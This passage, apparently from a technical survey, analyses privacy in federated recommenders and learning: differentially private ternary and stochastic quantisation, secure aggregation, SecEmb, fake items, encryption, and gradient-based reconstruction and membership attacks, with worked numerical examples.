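| 0.5 | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 0.08, 0.67, 0.25 |

An inactive customer's row now has as many non-zero entries, on average, as anyone else's. No output is more than three times as likely under one input as under another, so each entry has ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, the same as the coin procedure.

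Plain ternary quantisation is the special case A = |x| and B = R. It gives the correct sign with probability |x|/R and never gives the wrong one. Because A then depends on the private number, so does the probability of a zero. Jin and colleagues' description of a zero as perfect privacy therefore holds only for inputs of equal size, such as 0.5 and −0.5. If the entry is either 0.5 or 0, a zero is slight evidence for 0. With a fixed A, a zero is equally likely for every input and so reveals nothing.

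### The attacker's two kinds of error

Jin and colleagues state their guarantees as f-differential privacy, which describes the errors an attacker must make. Suppose the film service wants to know whether an entry is 0.5 or −0.5. Let α be the probability that it guesses −0.5 when the truth is 0.5, and β the probability of the opposite mistake. The trade-off function f(α) is the lowest β any attacker can achieve for a given α. If the message reveals nothing, f(α) = 1 − α.

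For plain ternary quantisation at R = 3, f(α) is 5/6 − α, or zero once α passes 5/6. For A = 1 and B = 3, it has three parts:

- 1 − 3α, for α up to 1/12
- 5/6 − α, for α between 1/12 and 3/4
- (1 − α)/3, for larger α

The middle part is the same as for the plain quantiser, so the film service's best guess is right 58% of the time in both cases. The two quantisers differ at α = 0, where the attacker never accuses anyone falsely. Such an attacker can still identify an entry of −0.5 a sixth of the time with plain quantisation, but never with the new quantiser.

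This matters more as rounds accumulate. In the earlier example of an entry that is either 0 or 0.01 throughout training, an attacker who had seen 300 rounds of plain ternary messages could guess correctly 82% of the time. With A = 1 and B = 3, the attacker's accuracy falls to 52%, because the outputs sometimes have the wrong sign and partly cancel.

The repair raises the variance of an entry of 0.1 from 0.29 under plain quantisation to 2.99, which is more than the 2 for Laplace noise at ε = 1. It therefore probably loses most of the accuracy advantage over Laplace noise that Mai and Pang measured. Removing the zeros reduces the noise. The randomised sign with A = 1 has a variance of 0.99 for the same entry and the same ε. However, the zeros lower δ at smaller values of ε. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, with c = 0.1, A = 0.25 and B = 0.5, the ternary version has δ = 0.05 at ε = ln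 2, while the randomised sign with the same A has δ = 0.1.

### Long gradients

For a gradient with many entries, Jin and colleagues use a single number, μ. Telling two inputs apart is then about as hard as telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. An attacker's best guess is right 52% of the time at μ = 0.1, 69% at μ = 1 and 84% at μ = 2. For d entries between −c and c,

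μ ≈ 2c√d / √(AB − c²)

Both μ and the variance depend on A and B only through their product. A participant can therefore send fewer non-zero entries, without losing accuracy or privacy, by lowering A and raising B so that AB stays fixed. But A must stay above c, so the non-zero share must exceed c²/(AB), which is about 8% when c = 0.5 and AB = 3.

Gaussian noise with variance AB − c² gives the same μ, and the ternary quantiser's variance is higher by at most c². Jin and colleagues conclude that, when the gradient has many entries, the quantiser reduces communication with almost no loss of privacy or accuracy.

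They also compared the quantiser with SQKR, which reduces each number to one bit, picks a few of the bits at random and then randomises them. On 1,000 vectors of 250 numbers, both methods had the same message size and squared error. Jin and colleagues reported ε values of 0.05, 0.2 and 3.9 for the ternary quantiser, with δ = 0, where SQKR had 1, 2 and 5. Strictly, δ can't be zero at those values, because all 250 entries could come out non-zero and favour the same input. Keeping δ at zero despite that possibility would raise the 3.9 to about 63. Such a message will never occur in practice, though, and the bell-curve formula gives a δ of less than one in a million when ε is 3.9.

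Long gradients still need a lot of noise to protect them, even when the film service can't be certain of their values. If a customer's six-number row contains either six entries of 0.5 or six of −0.5, the service can guess which correctly 76% of the time at A = 1 and B = 3, compared with 83% for plain quantisation. For a 36-number matrix at the same settings, it succeeds about 96% of the time. Lowering that to 69% would take AB ≈ 36, which means twelve times the variance.

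### Majority voting

*TernaryVote* (Jin, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantiser to train neural networks. Each participant sends its ternary gradient, and the server replies with the majority sign for each parameter, as in signSGD, or zero if there is a tie. This shortens the download as well as the upload. No participant can ruin the model by sending an enormous gradient, because everyone has one vote per parameter. Training still converges when attackers reverse the signs of the true gradient, provided they are fewer than the honest participants.

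TernaryVote's privacy analysis improves on the one Xiang and Su published in 2023 for the randomised sign. They added up the worst-case privacy loss for every entry, which gives ε = d ln((B + c)/(B − c)), so ε grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d. TernaryVote's μ grows only with √d, because the evidence from different entries partly cancels.

For a model with 100 million parameters, √d is 10,000. If B is 20,000 times c, the linear formula gives ε ≈ 10,000, which is effectively no guarantee, while the square-root formula gives μ ≈ 1 for the same messages. To reach ε = 1 by the linear formula, B would have to be another 10,000 times larger, which would make the variance 100 million times larger and the gradients too noisy for any model to train on. The improvement comes from the accounting, which ignores messages that are possible but extremely rare.

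Jin and colleagues also allow for averaging. If a participant averages the gradients of b training examples, one example has less influence on the result:

μ ≈ 2c√d / √((A − c)Bb² + Bbc − c²)

With c = 0.5, A = 1 and B = 3, averaging ten examples lowers μ by a factor of 7.7. The factor is less than ten because the other nine examples might push an entry close to c, where the rarer sign is least likely and so most revealing.

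The experiments tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Of the 100 participants, 50 took part in each of 200 rounds, and about 1% of the entries in each message were non-zero. In the TernaryMean version, the server averages the messages instead of taking a vote.

| μ per round | Gaussian noise, entries dropped at random | TernaryMean | TernaryVote |
|---|---|---|---|
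| 0.1 | 32.8% | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| 1 | 71.6% | 75.9% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gaussian noise. Dropping entries at random probably makes that method more private too, as Jin and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper, but the analysis does not account for this.

These values of μ also cover only one round. Over k rounds, μ grows by a factor of √k, and each participant joined about 100 rounds, so the totals are ten times as large. At a total of 10, an attacker would almost never guess wrong. Only the setting in the first row, with a total of 1, gives meaningful protection over all of training, and its accuracy is about 61%. The true totals are lower, because each participant trains on a random sample of its data in each round and the analysis doesn't include the privacy this adds.

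TernaryVote has also been tested against Yue and colleagues' attack, which takes quantisation into account. At μ = 1, with batches of 32 ImageNet pictures, the reconstructions scored 0.446 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person. They scored 0.365 when the defence used Gaussian noise and dropped entries instead, so the ternary messages hid the pictures better.

### Choosing the rounding probabilities

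Ternary values are too coarse for some training tasks. *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (2025) starts from 2^b evenly spaced levels. The quantiser finds the two levels on either side of a number and picks the nearer one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the farther one otherwise. Among rules that keep the odds between the two levels within a factor of e^ε, this one has the smallest squared error. At ε = 0 it is a coin toss, and at a very large ε it is ordinary rounding to the nearest level.

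Unlike stochastic rounding, the rule is biased. With levels at 0 and 1 and ε = ln 3, every number below 0.5 has an average output of 0.25, whether it is 0.01 or 0.49. Neither an attacker nor the server can therefore recover the exact number by averaging many messages. The paper's bound on the training error contains a term that grows with every round, so training for too long can make the model worse.

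The guarantee has a serious gap because the condition on the odds compares only numbers that lie between the same two levels. With 16 levels from −3 to 3, for instance, 1.1 becomes either 1.0 or 1.4, and −1.1 becomes either −1.0 or −1.4. Anyone who sees a single message can tell the two apart with certainty, even at ε = 0. The guarantee covers the full range only when b is 1, since there are then just two levels.

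This gap also explains much of the quantiser's advantage over Laplace noise. On numbers between −10 and 10, with six bits and ε = 0.1, the quantiser's squared error was about 300 times smaller. But the Laplace noise had to hide differences of up to 20, while the quantiser hid only differences within one step of 0.32.

The accuracy results point to the same problem. In a test on handwritten digits, the model had 159,010 parameters, each with ε = 0.000001, for a total of about 0.16 per message. It reached about 70% accuracy after 20 rounds, and 80% when the server also optimised which devices took part and how much weight each received. At such a small ε, the choice between neighbouring levels is almost exactly a fair coin toss, so it gives the server practically no information. The model must have learned from the pair of levels each number fell between, and the guarantee doesn't protect that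 information.

With Laplace noise, the model reached only 41%. Ordinary stochastic rounding, which has no privacy guarantee, gives a more accurate model than the private rule, but the paper does not report by how much.

The quantiser stopped a reconstruction attack that applied Zhu, Liu and Han's search to six-bit messages, each computed from one handwritten digit. The table gives the similarity between the original and the reconstruction after 40 steps, where 1 means identical.

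| Digit | Ordinary stochastic rounding | Private rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.127 | 0.012 |

The attacker searched for a picture whose gradient directly matched the message, without accounting for the biased rounding. An attacker who knew the rounding rule could instead search for pictures whose gradients fall between the right pairs of quantisation levels.

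### Shrinking the steps over time

To keep the total δ finite over unlimited rounds, Zhang and colleagues' May 2026 method uses stochastic rounding on a grid whose spacing d_t shrinks from round to round. If changing one data point moves a participant's message by at most Δ_t in round t, the δ for that round is at most Δ_t/d_t.

The total stays finite because Δ_t shrinks faster than the spacing. Participants collect new data in every round and use the average gradient over everything collected so far, so one data point has a weight of 1/1,000 after 1,000 rounds. The learning rate also falls. In the first experiment, the spacing shrank only to between 1% and 1.5% of its starting size over the same period. The smaller spacing also reduces the rounding noise, which lets the model converge to the exact solution.

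The proof relies on that constant supply of new data. A recommender that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of ratings would give each rating the same weight in every round, so only the learning rate would reduce Δ_t. With the settings the theorem allows, the sum of the δs would again grow without limit.

The theorem's condition on the starting spacing also guarantees only that the total δ is at most 1, the value Zhang and colleagues criticised in Wang and Başar's method. A participant can lower this bound by starting with a wider grid, but reducing it from 1 to 0.01 requires a spacing 100 times as wide, which makes the variance up to 10,000 times as large. In the experiments, the total δ levelled off below 1 after about 50 rounds, and wider grids lowered it further.

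Even a small δ would protect only one data point. Participants send their parameters, and a finer grid lets their neighbours learn those parameters more precisely. If the parameters described a person's tastes, the neighbours would learn those tastes accurately, though not whether any particular rating had contributed to them.

In a test on brain recordings from nine people, an attacker reconstructed the recordings from the messages and tried to identify whose they were. The attacker succeeded 74.3% of the time against a standard method with no protection and 14.5% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' method, compared with 11% for random guessing. Some of that protection may come from averaging the gradients over old data, which the standard method does not do.

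### Adding noise before quantising

A participant can also add ordinary noise to its message before quantising it. The privacy proof is then short, because no calculation on a message that is already differentially private can weaken its guarantee, so the quantiser only has to save bandwidth. Gaussian noise can move a number to any level, so every output is possible for every input.

Rounding can add little extra error. Stochastic rounding to levels 1 apart adds at most 0.25 to the variance, while Laplace noise at ε = 1 already adds 2. However, the message needs more than three levels because the noise widens the range of values.

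*Differentially Private Distributed Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Quantized Communication* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2024) uses this order in a system without a server. Participants planning a longer training run average over more data samples per round, which shrinks the effect of any one sample and keeps the total privacy loss finite. A finite total can still be useless, because the paper's formula sets δ for round k to 1/(k + 1)^ν, with the first round numbered 0, so δ is 1 in the first round and at least 1 in total. Multiplying every δ by a small constant would fix this with little extra noise, since the noise required grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ).

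Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Optimization with Amplified Privacy via Efficient Communication*, reject combining quantisation with Gaussian noise because, they argue, quantising destroys the noise's distribution and makes the privacy analysis intractable. They instead send only the largest entries of the noisy message. Their objection applies to attempts to prove that quantising itself adds privacy. Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does, so their argument, which relies on the noise for privacy, still holds.

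### Messages designed to be added up

Some quantisers protect only the sum of many participants' messages, so they need secure aggregation. They output integers because the cryptographic protocols that compute this sum work on integers.

In the Poisson binomial mechanism (2022), a participant turns its number x into the bias of a coin, with heads having probability

1/2 + θx/c

where θ is a setting below 1/2. It tosses the coin M times and sends the number of heads. The server adds up the counts from N participants, subtracts the MN/2 heads it would expect from fair coins, and multiplies by c/(MNθ) to estimate the average x. Any count from 0 to M is possible for any input. With one toss, the mechanism is the randomised sign.

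Jin and colleagues worked out what a single participant's count reveals if the server sees it without secure aggregation. Here too, shorter messages are more private, because using fewer tosses both shortens the message and reveals less, though it also makes the estimate less accurate.

In an older method, binomial noise, a participant instead rounds its number to an integer and adds the number of heads from M fair coin tosses, so more tosses mean more noise and more privacy. The lowest and highest totals still reveal something about the input, but they are extremely rare when M is large. For M = 500, Jin and colleagues improved the known guarantee from ε = 3.18 and δ = 0.044 to ε = 1.67 and δ = 0.039, and showed that δ can be as small as 10⁻¹³⁵ if ε is larger. Discrete Gaussian and Skellam noise have no largest value, so a participant would have to clip them to fit a short message, and clipping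 usually introduces bias.

### One-bit recommenders

In *SIGN-FCF*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use one-bit messages for matrix factorisation on phones. They combine signSGD with differential privacy and offer three versions of the one-bit compressor for different privacy requirements. They conclude from tests on three real datasets that the method protects users without compromising accuracy.

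Such a conclusion depends heavily on the privacy setting. In the earlier example, a phone trains on a film and has a gradient row of 64 numbers, each of size 0.05. Plain ternary quantisation at R = 3 gave the server a 66% chance of proving in one round that the phone had trained on the film. With the randomised sign at A = 1, the server never gets proof. Even if it knew what the row would look like, it could correctly guess whether the phone had trained on the film only 58% of the time.

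To achieve this, the phone must send a random sign for every number in every film's row, including films its owner never rated. For the 3,952 films in MovieLens-1M, this takes 32 kilobytes per round. Sending the exact rows for the 151 films an average user rated would take 39 kilobytes, so quantising saves little bandwidth.

The noise from unrated films also ends up in the model. If all 6,040 users take part, the random signs add noise with a standard deviation of about 78 to each number in the summed gradient. An average film has about 231 ratings, which would contribute only 11.6 even if all their gradients pointed the same way. Under the same assumption, the 3,428 people who rated *American Beauty* would contribute 171. The model could learn about famous films from one round, but would need about 45 rounds before the signal for an average film matched the noise. By then, a server that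 had stored one phone's messages could tell, about 91% of the time, whether the phone's owner had rated that film.

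## Encryption, secure aggregation and fake items

With the randomised sign, a phone hides which films it trained on by sending noise for the whole catalogue, which slows training badly. A phone can instead send misleading gradients for a limited number of unrated films. It can also use cryptography so that the server can read only the total of many phones' gradients.

### Fake items

In FedGNN and its successor FedPerGNN, each phone uploads the real gradients along with random ones for some items its owner never rated. The non-zero rows then no longer show exactly which items the owner rated.

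In plain matrix factorisation, the server can separate random gradients from real ones after one upload, because the real rows are all multiples of the user's vector p and a random row almost never points the same way. *LightFR* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes another scheme, FedRec, in which phones sample "virtual" items. If a phone gives such an item an invented rating and computes the gradient as usual, the fake row has the form −2ep, so it lies on the same line as the real ones. However, the shared model then learns partly from invented ratings.

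Fake films drawn afresh each round give less protection as rounds accumulate, as fresh negative examples do, because only the real films are certain to appear every time. The average MovieLens-1M user has rated 166 films. If the phone adds 664 fakes to these in each round, only about 20 unrated films would appear in all of three rounds, along with the 166 real ones. Keeping the same fakes throughout prevents this. But when the owner rates a new film, its appearance on the list reveals that it is real, unless the phone adds some new fakes at the same time.

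Even in a single round, the server can use a film's popularity to help judge whether a listed rating is real. Before any upload, the chance that a random user has rated *American Beauty* is 57%. If it appears among that user's 830 listed films, the chance rises to 88%, because a phone would seldom have picked it as a fake. For a film that only ten people rated, appearing on the list raises the chance to just 1%. Uniformly drawn fakes therefore hide ratings of obscure films well, but not those of popular films. If the phone picked each unrated film with four times the probability that a random user has rated it, up to a maximum of 1, *American Beauty* would always be on the list and its presence would reveal nothing. The chance that a user had rated the obscure film, given that it was listed, would rise to 20%.

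The closest tests of fake items are the membership attacks on negative examples, where four unrated items also accompany every real one. RAIFLE distinguished the real items from the unrated ones almost perfectly on MovieLens-100K from one upload. Fakes with plausible invented ratings should be harder to detect than negative examples, since the server can't assume their label is zero.

Random fakes also slow training. With four fakes per real rating, an average MovieLens-1M film would receive about 1,012 fake rows and 253 real ones if everyone took part. If the fake rows average zero, their sum is about 32 times the size of a single row, while the sum of the real rows is at most 253 times that size. The damage is moderate for an average film but severe for a rare one, which has few real rows.

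### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation removes the need for random fakes by hiding each phone's numbers. Yang and colleagues' 2021 recommender uses a version that Keith Bonawitz and others at Google published in 2017. Every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its gradient and the other subtracts it.

For example, three phones, A, B and C, might have gradients of 6, −2 and 3 for one parameter, rounded to whole numbers. A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on 75, and B and C on 18. They do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

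| Phone | Gradient | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | + 40 + 75 | 20 |
| B | −2 | − 40 + 18 | 77 |
| C | 3 | − 75 − 18 | 11 |

The uploads add up to 108, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101, and 7 is the true sum of the gradients. Each upload is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, whatever the gradient was, so a single upload gives the server no information about it. A negative total would appear as a remainder above 50.

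If phone C loses its connection before uploading, its masks stay in the total and ruin it. The phones therefore give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand. A large enough group of phones can then help the server remove the missing phone's masks.

Secure aggregation prevents most of the leaks from individual uploads: the list of non-zero rows, the common direction of those rows, the equations from two rounds, and the matching of one person's updates over time. Its main drawback is the bandwidth it uses. A masked zero looks like any other number, so each phone has to upload a row for every item in the catalogue. With 62,423 films and vectors of 64 numbers, an upload split between two servers takes 32 MB per round, according to Mai and colleagues.

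Ternary gradients are whole numbers once the fixed scale R is factored out, so they suit this kind of sum. With three companies, each entry of the total takes one of seven values, from −3 to 3, and needs three bits. The masked MovieLens-1M user embeddings would take up 13.6 kB instead of 145 kB. Sending only the non-zero entries took about 2.6 kB, but masking rules that out. Secure aggregation gives three companies less protection than it gives thousands of phones. Each company can subtract its own message from the total, and any non-zero row in the remainder shows that the customer is active at one of the other two.

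### SecEmb

Peihua Mai, the first author of the VerFedGNN paper, presented SecEmb with colleagues at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. SecEmb gives the privacy of secure aggregation without the long uploads by exploiting the fact that a phone changes only a few item rows. It needs two servers that do not share what they receive.

Say the catalogue has four films and the phone has a gradient of −3 for the second one, so the full update is (0, −3, 0, 0). The phone could split this into two random-looking lists, such as (5, 1, −7, 2) and (−5, −4, 7, −2), and send one to each server. Neither list reveals anything by itself. Each server adds up the lists from all phones, and when the servers combine their totals, the random parts cancel.

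Phones can download embeddings privately in a similar way. Suppose the four films have one-number embeddings of 4, 9, 2 and 7, and the phone wants the second. It splits the selector (0, 1, 0, 0) into (5, 2, −7, 2) and (−5, −1, 7, −2), and sends one list to each server. Each server multiplies its list by the embeddings, entry by entry, and returns the sum. The phone receives 38 and −29, which add up to 9, the second film's embedding. Neither list on its own reveals which film the phone requested.

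These lists are still as long as the catalogue. SecEmb uses function secret sharing to replace the two lists with two short keys. Each server expands its key into a full list, but the key's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. For a catalogue of 93,386 businesses, a key takes about 280 bytes per item, and the gradient takes another 256 bytes. The phone uses the same positions for downloading and uploading, so it doesn't resend the part of the key that encodes them.

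The number of keys could still reveal how many items someone has rated. SecEmb therefore sets the same number for everyone, 300 on MovieLens-1M, and phones with fewer ratings make up the difference with zero gradients. These fake items add no noise to the model, because the cryptography hides the zeros. Phones with more than 300 ratings send a random selection each round, so the method isn't strictly lossless for heavy users, although Mai and colleagues call it lossless.

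Mai and colleagues compared SecEmb with an efficient two-server protocol that sends the full table. The figures below are for matrix factorisation, per user per round.

| Dataset | Items | Upload: full table, SecEmb | Download: full table, SecEmb | Phone's computing time: full table, SecEmb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1,682 | 0.86 MB, 0.17 MB | 0.43 MB, 0.10 MB | 0.79 ms, 0.31 ms |
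| MovieLens-1M | 3,883 | 1.99 MB, 0.27 MB | 0.99 MB, 0.15 MB | 1.80 ms, 0.47 ms |
| MovieLens-25M | 62,423 | 31.96 MB, 0.51 MB | 15.98 MB, 0.26 MB | 28.67 ms, 0.72 ms |
| Yelp sample | 93,386 | 47.81 MB, 0.52 MB | 23.91 MB, 0.26 MB | 51.04 ms, 0.74 ms |

SecEmb's headline savings of 90-fold in communication and 70-fold in computation come from the Yelp sample. The bandwidth saving matters there, but the computing time saved is only a twentieth of a second. The savings also depend on the model. SecEmb reduced uploads on MovieLens-100K by only 5% with DeepFM, a recommender that includes a large neural network, because most of DeepFM's parameters don't belong to items.

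SecEmb's advantage over lossy compression grows with the size of the catalogue. For matrix factorisation, ternary gradients (TernGrad) reduced uploads eightfold on every dataset. This was slightly better than SecEmb on the two smallest datasets, but SecEmb achieved a 62-fold reduction on MovieLens-25M. On an Amazon dataset with 9.3 million products, SecEmb reduced uploads about 2,500-fold. It also avoids the average 1.74% increase in RMSE that ternary gradients caused. The comparison covers only size and accuracy, because TernGrad's data-dependent scale gives no privacy guarantee.

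Other protocols also exploit sparse updates, but they leak more. In TopkSecAgg, a phone discloses the positions of its non-zero gradients mixed with some fake positions, and Mai and colleagues object that the server can narrow the rated items to a much smaller set. SecAggMask also leaves some gradient values unmasked.

SecEmb's weak point is that its two servers can read every upload if they pool their data. Mai and colleagues suggest that the recommender company run one server and an outside firm the other. Uploads stay private as long as one server is honest, even if the other conspires with any number of users. Using more than two servers would make the keys much longer, because their length would then grow with roughly the square root of the number of items.

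### Encrypting the scale and sending the signs

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it prevents the same leaks as masks. Chai and colleagues used it for matrix factorisation in 2019. It is very slow. In a test by Mai and colleagues on MovieLens-1M, the server needed 127 minutes to process one round with 100 users, compared with about five seconds for SecEmb. Also, if all the phones hold the same decryption key, one dishonest user can pass it to the server.

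In the 2020 scheme by Zhu and colleagues, the participants generate the key together, and more than half of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. Each participant uses TernGrad to convert its gradient into a scale for each layer and a pattern of −1s, 0s and 1s, then encrypts only the scales. For an image network with 1.6 million parameters, this reduced the upload to 0.39 MB. Encrypting every number with Paillier, a common homomorphic method, would have required 595 MB, about 96 times the size of the unencrypted gradient.

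Multiplying each pattern by its own scale would produce a huge number of encrypted values to decrypt, so the server averages the scales and the patterns separately and multiplies the two averages. Suppose one participant has scale 1 and pattern (1, 0), and another has scale 3 and pattern (0, 1). The true average gradient is (0.5, 1.5), but the server gets (1, 1). Zhu and colleagues argue that the scales are nearly equal in practice, and found almost no loss of accuracy on three tasks.

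The server sees the average scale after decryption, which undermines the privacy argument. If the scales are nearly equal, the average closely approximates each participant's scale. If they differ a lot, each participant's scale stays hidden, but the model learns from distorted gradients.

For a recommender, the unencrypted pattern is the more serious leak. In the earlier example, the phone's gradients were (−0.6, −1.2) for film A and (−0.2, −0.4) for film B, both of which the user watched, and (0.3, 0.6) for film C, a negative example. With a scale of 1.2, A's row contains at least one −1 in every round, B's does in 44% of rounds, and C's contains at least one 1 in 62%. Anyone reading the pattern learns that the phone trained on these films and can tell the watched films from the negative example by their opposite signs. An attacker who averages the patterns over many rounds recovers the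 whole gradient apart from its scale. Zhu and colleagues ran no attack to check how much the signs reveal. Their scheme would protect a recommender better if the participants also masked the patterns, which would add a few bits per entry.

### What a sum still reveals

Masks, SecEmb and full encryption all give the server an exact total, which can expose an individual's update. If there are only two participants, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. An attacker who controls 99 of 100 accounts can recover the remaining account's update in the same way. Requiring a minimum number of participants doesn't prevent this, since fake accounts count towards the minimum.

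A sum over many honest users can also contain parts that come from one person. Suppose 100 of the 6,040 MovieLens-1M users take part in a round. For a film that 60 people have rated, the chance that exactly one of them is in the group is about 37%. The film's row in the total is then that person's exact gradient, −2ep. If several rarely rated films have rows pointing in the same direction, they almost certainly belong to the same person, so the server learns that this person rated those films and the direction of their vector. It can narrow down the person's identity only to the 100 phones in the group. Training on negative examples largely prevents this leak, because about 17 other phones in the group would then contribute to each film's row.

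Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, published in November, show how much an average can reveal about text. Their attacker is an ordinary participant in the joint training of a language model. It downloads the model before and after a round, works out the average gradient, and subtracts its own share. It then repeats four steps:

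1. It finds which tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, the others trained on. In many models these are the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient, the same leak that reveals rated items.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradient and by which continuations the language model finds likely.
3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would produce and checks whether this appears in the average with the same strength for at least three of the candidate's tokens.
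4. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences that pass, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

In one test, four participants each trained on 32 sentences from film reviews. The attacker found 51 of the 128 sentences on the first pass and another 49 after repeated subtraction, and produced no false ones. Across the tests, the attacker recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly, from averages covering up to four times as many tokens as there are numbers in each of the model's internal vectors. Three earlier attacks, designed for a server that sees individual gradients, recovered no complete sentences. The text recovered from Enron emails included phone numbers and a street address.

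The attack's recovery rate fell to about 40% with 512 short sentences and approached zero for much larger totals. The abstract reports 100% precision, but in a test with longer passages, precision was 80% at 64 tokens and 67% at 96. The full method requires a network design that GPT-2 lacks. On GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were exact.

Shrikanth and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the gradients stopped exact recovery at every noise level they tried, whereas clipping had no effect. The attack also failed when the server used FedAdam, which divides each step by a measure of the gradient's size. In the first round, this leaves little more than the gradient's signs. VerFedGNN's Adagrad does the same in its first round, although the server's operator still sees the gradients before the division. Ternary noise would probably stop the attack too, because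 step 3 accepts only very close matches. An attack designed for the altered gradients might do better, as Shrikanth and colleagues acknowledge for FedAdam.

Subtraction could also work on a recommender's total. If the server has learned the directions of two users' vectors from films that only one of them rated, it can split a row to which only those two contributed. Checking a guess is harder than with text, though, because a recommender's user vectors stay on the phones. A language model's parameters are all shared, so the attacker can compute exactly what a sentence would contribute.

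These results make it risky to treat aggregation as a complete defence. In *A Privacy Preserving System for Movie Recommendations Using Federated Learning*, Neumann, Lutz and colleagues (2023) state that their system prevents reconstruction by combining phones' updates early, but only conjecture that its lossy quantisation also helps. Combining updates early certainly makes reconstruction harder, but the text attack shows that "prevents" is too strong without a limit on what the combined update can reveal.

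Differential privacy can provide that limit. In SecEmb, each of the two servers can add Gaussian noise to its own total before they combine the totals. If 100 phones each added noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the combined total would have standard deviation 10σ, compared with about 1.4σ if only the two servers added it. On MovieLens-1M, adding noise at the servers instead of on the phones improved performance by more than 57% for ε below 1.5. The integer noise mechanisms designed for sums offer a similar gain with a single server. SecEmb's guarantee covers one interaction at a time, so a heavy user's general tastes may still show.

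### Masking the ratings themselves

Yang and colleagues also propose a "personalised mask". Each phone first trains a small private model on its owner's ratings, using facts such as a film's genre. It then subtracts this model's predictions from the ratings and uses the remainders in federated training. If someone gives 5 to a film for which the private model predicts 4.6, the phone trains the shared model on 0.4 and later adds 4.6 to the shared model's prediction.

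The method doesn't reduce accuracy. On MovieLens-100K, the RMSE fell from 0.949 for ordinary federated matrix factorisation to 0.922 for the best version, partly because the private model uses information that the ordinary method ignores. However, the method requires extra training on the phone. Users whose private model predicts badly also need secure aggregation, because their remainders still reveal most of the original rating.

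The masks don't hide which films a user rated, since only those films have non-zero gradients. It is also uncertain how well they hide the ratings themselves. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who guesses a user's favourites by choosing the films with the highest remainders. When the attacker chose a small fraction of the films, fewer than half of the guesses were right for most users. But a random choice of a tenth of the films would be right only a tenth of the time, so an attack that gets nearly half right would still reveal a lot.

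### Binary codes in the model

LightFR changes the model instead of the ratings or the message. Every user and item vector consists only of +1s and −1s, and the phones and the server learn these binary codes together. If a user has the code (+1, −1, +1, +1) and a film has (+1, −1, −1, +1), the codes differ in one position out of four. Their inner product is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, so ranking films only requires counting mismatched bits, which a phone can do very quickly. A 64-bit code takes 8 bytes, compared with 256 bytes for a vector of 64 32-bit numbers.

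Ternary quantisation sends a rough version of a precise gradient, and an attacker can recover the precise one by averaging. In LightFR, averaging can't reveal a more precise user vector, because none exists. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that this prevents attacks that solve for ratings from exact gradients, but LightFR gives no guarantee like that of differential privacy. The user vector summarises a person's tastes, and a server that learned it could rank the whole catalogue for that person. If a phone sends updates only for the films its owner rated, the server can also tell which films those are.

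Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that LightFR gave more accurate recommendations than several federated systems on four datasets, while Mai and colleagues describe it as sacrificing accuracy for efficiency. Both can be true, since a well-trained binary model may beat older federated methods and still be less accurate than the best full-precision model.
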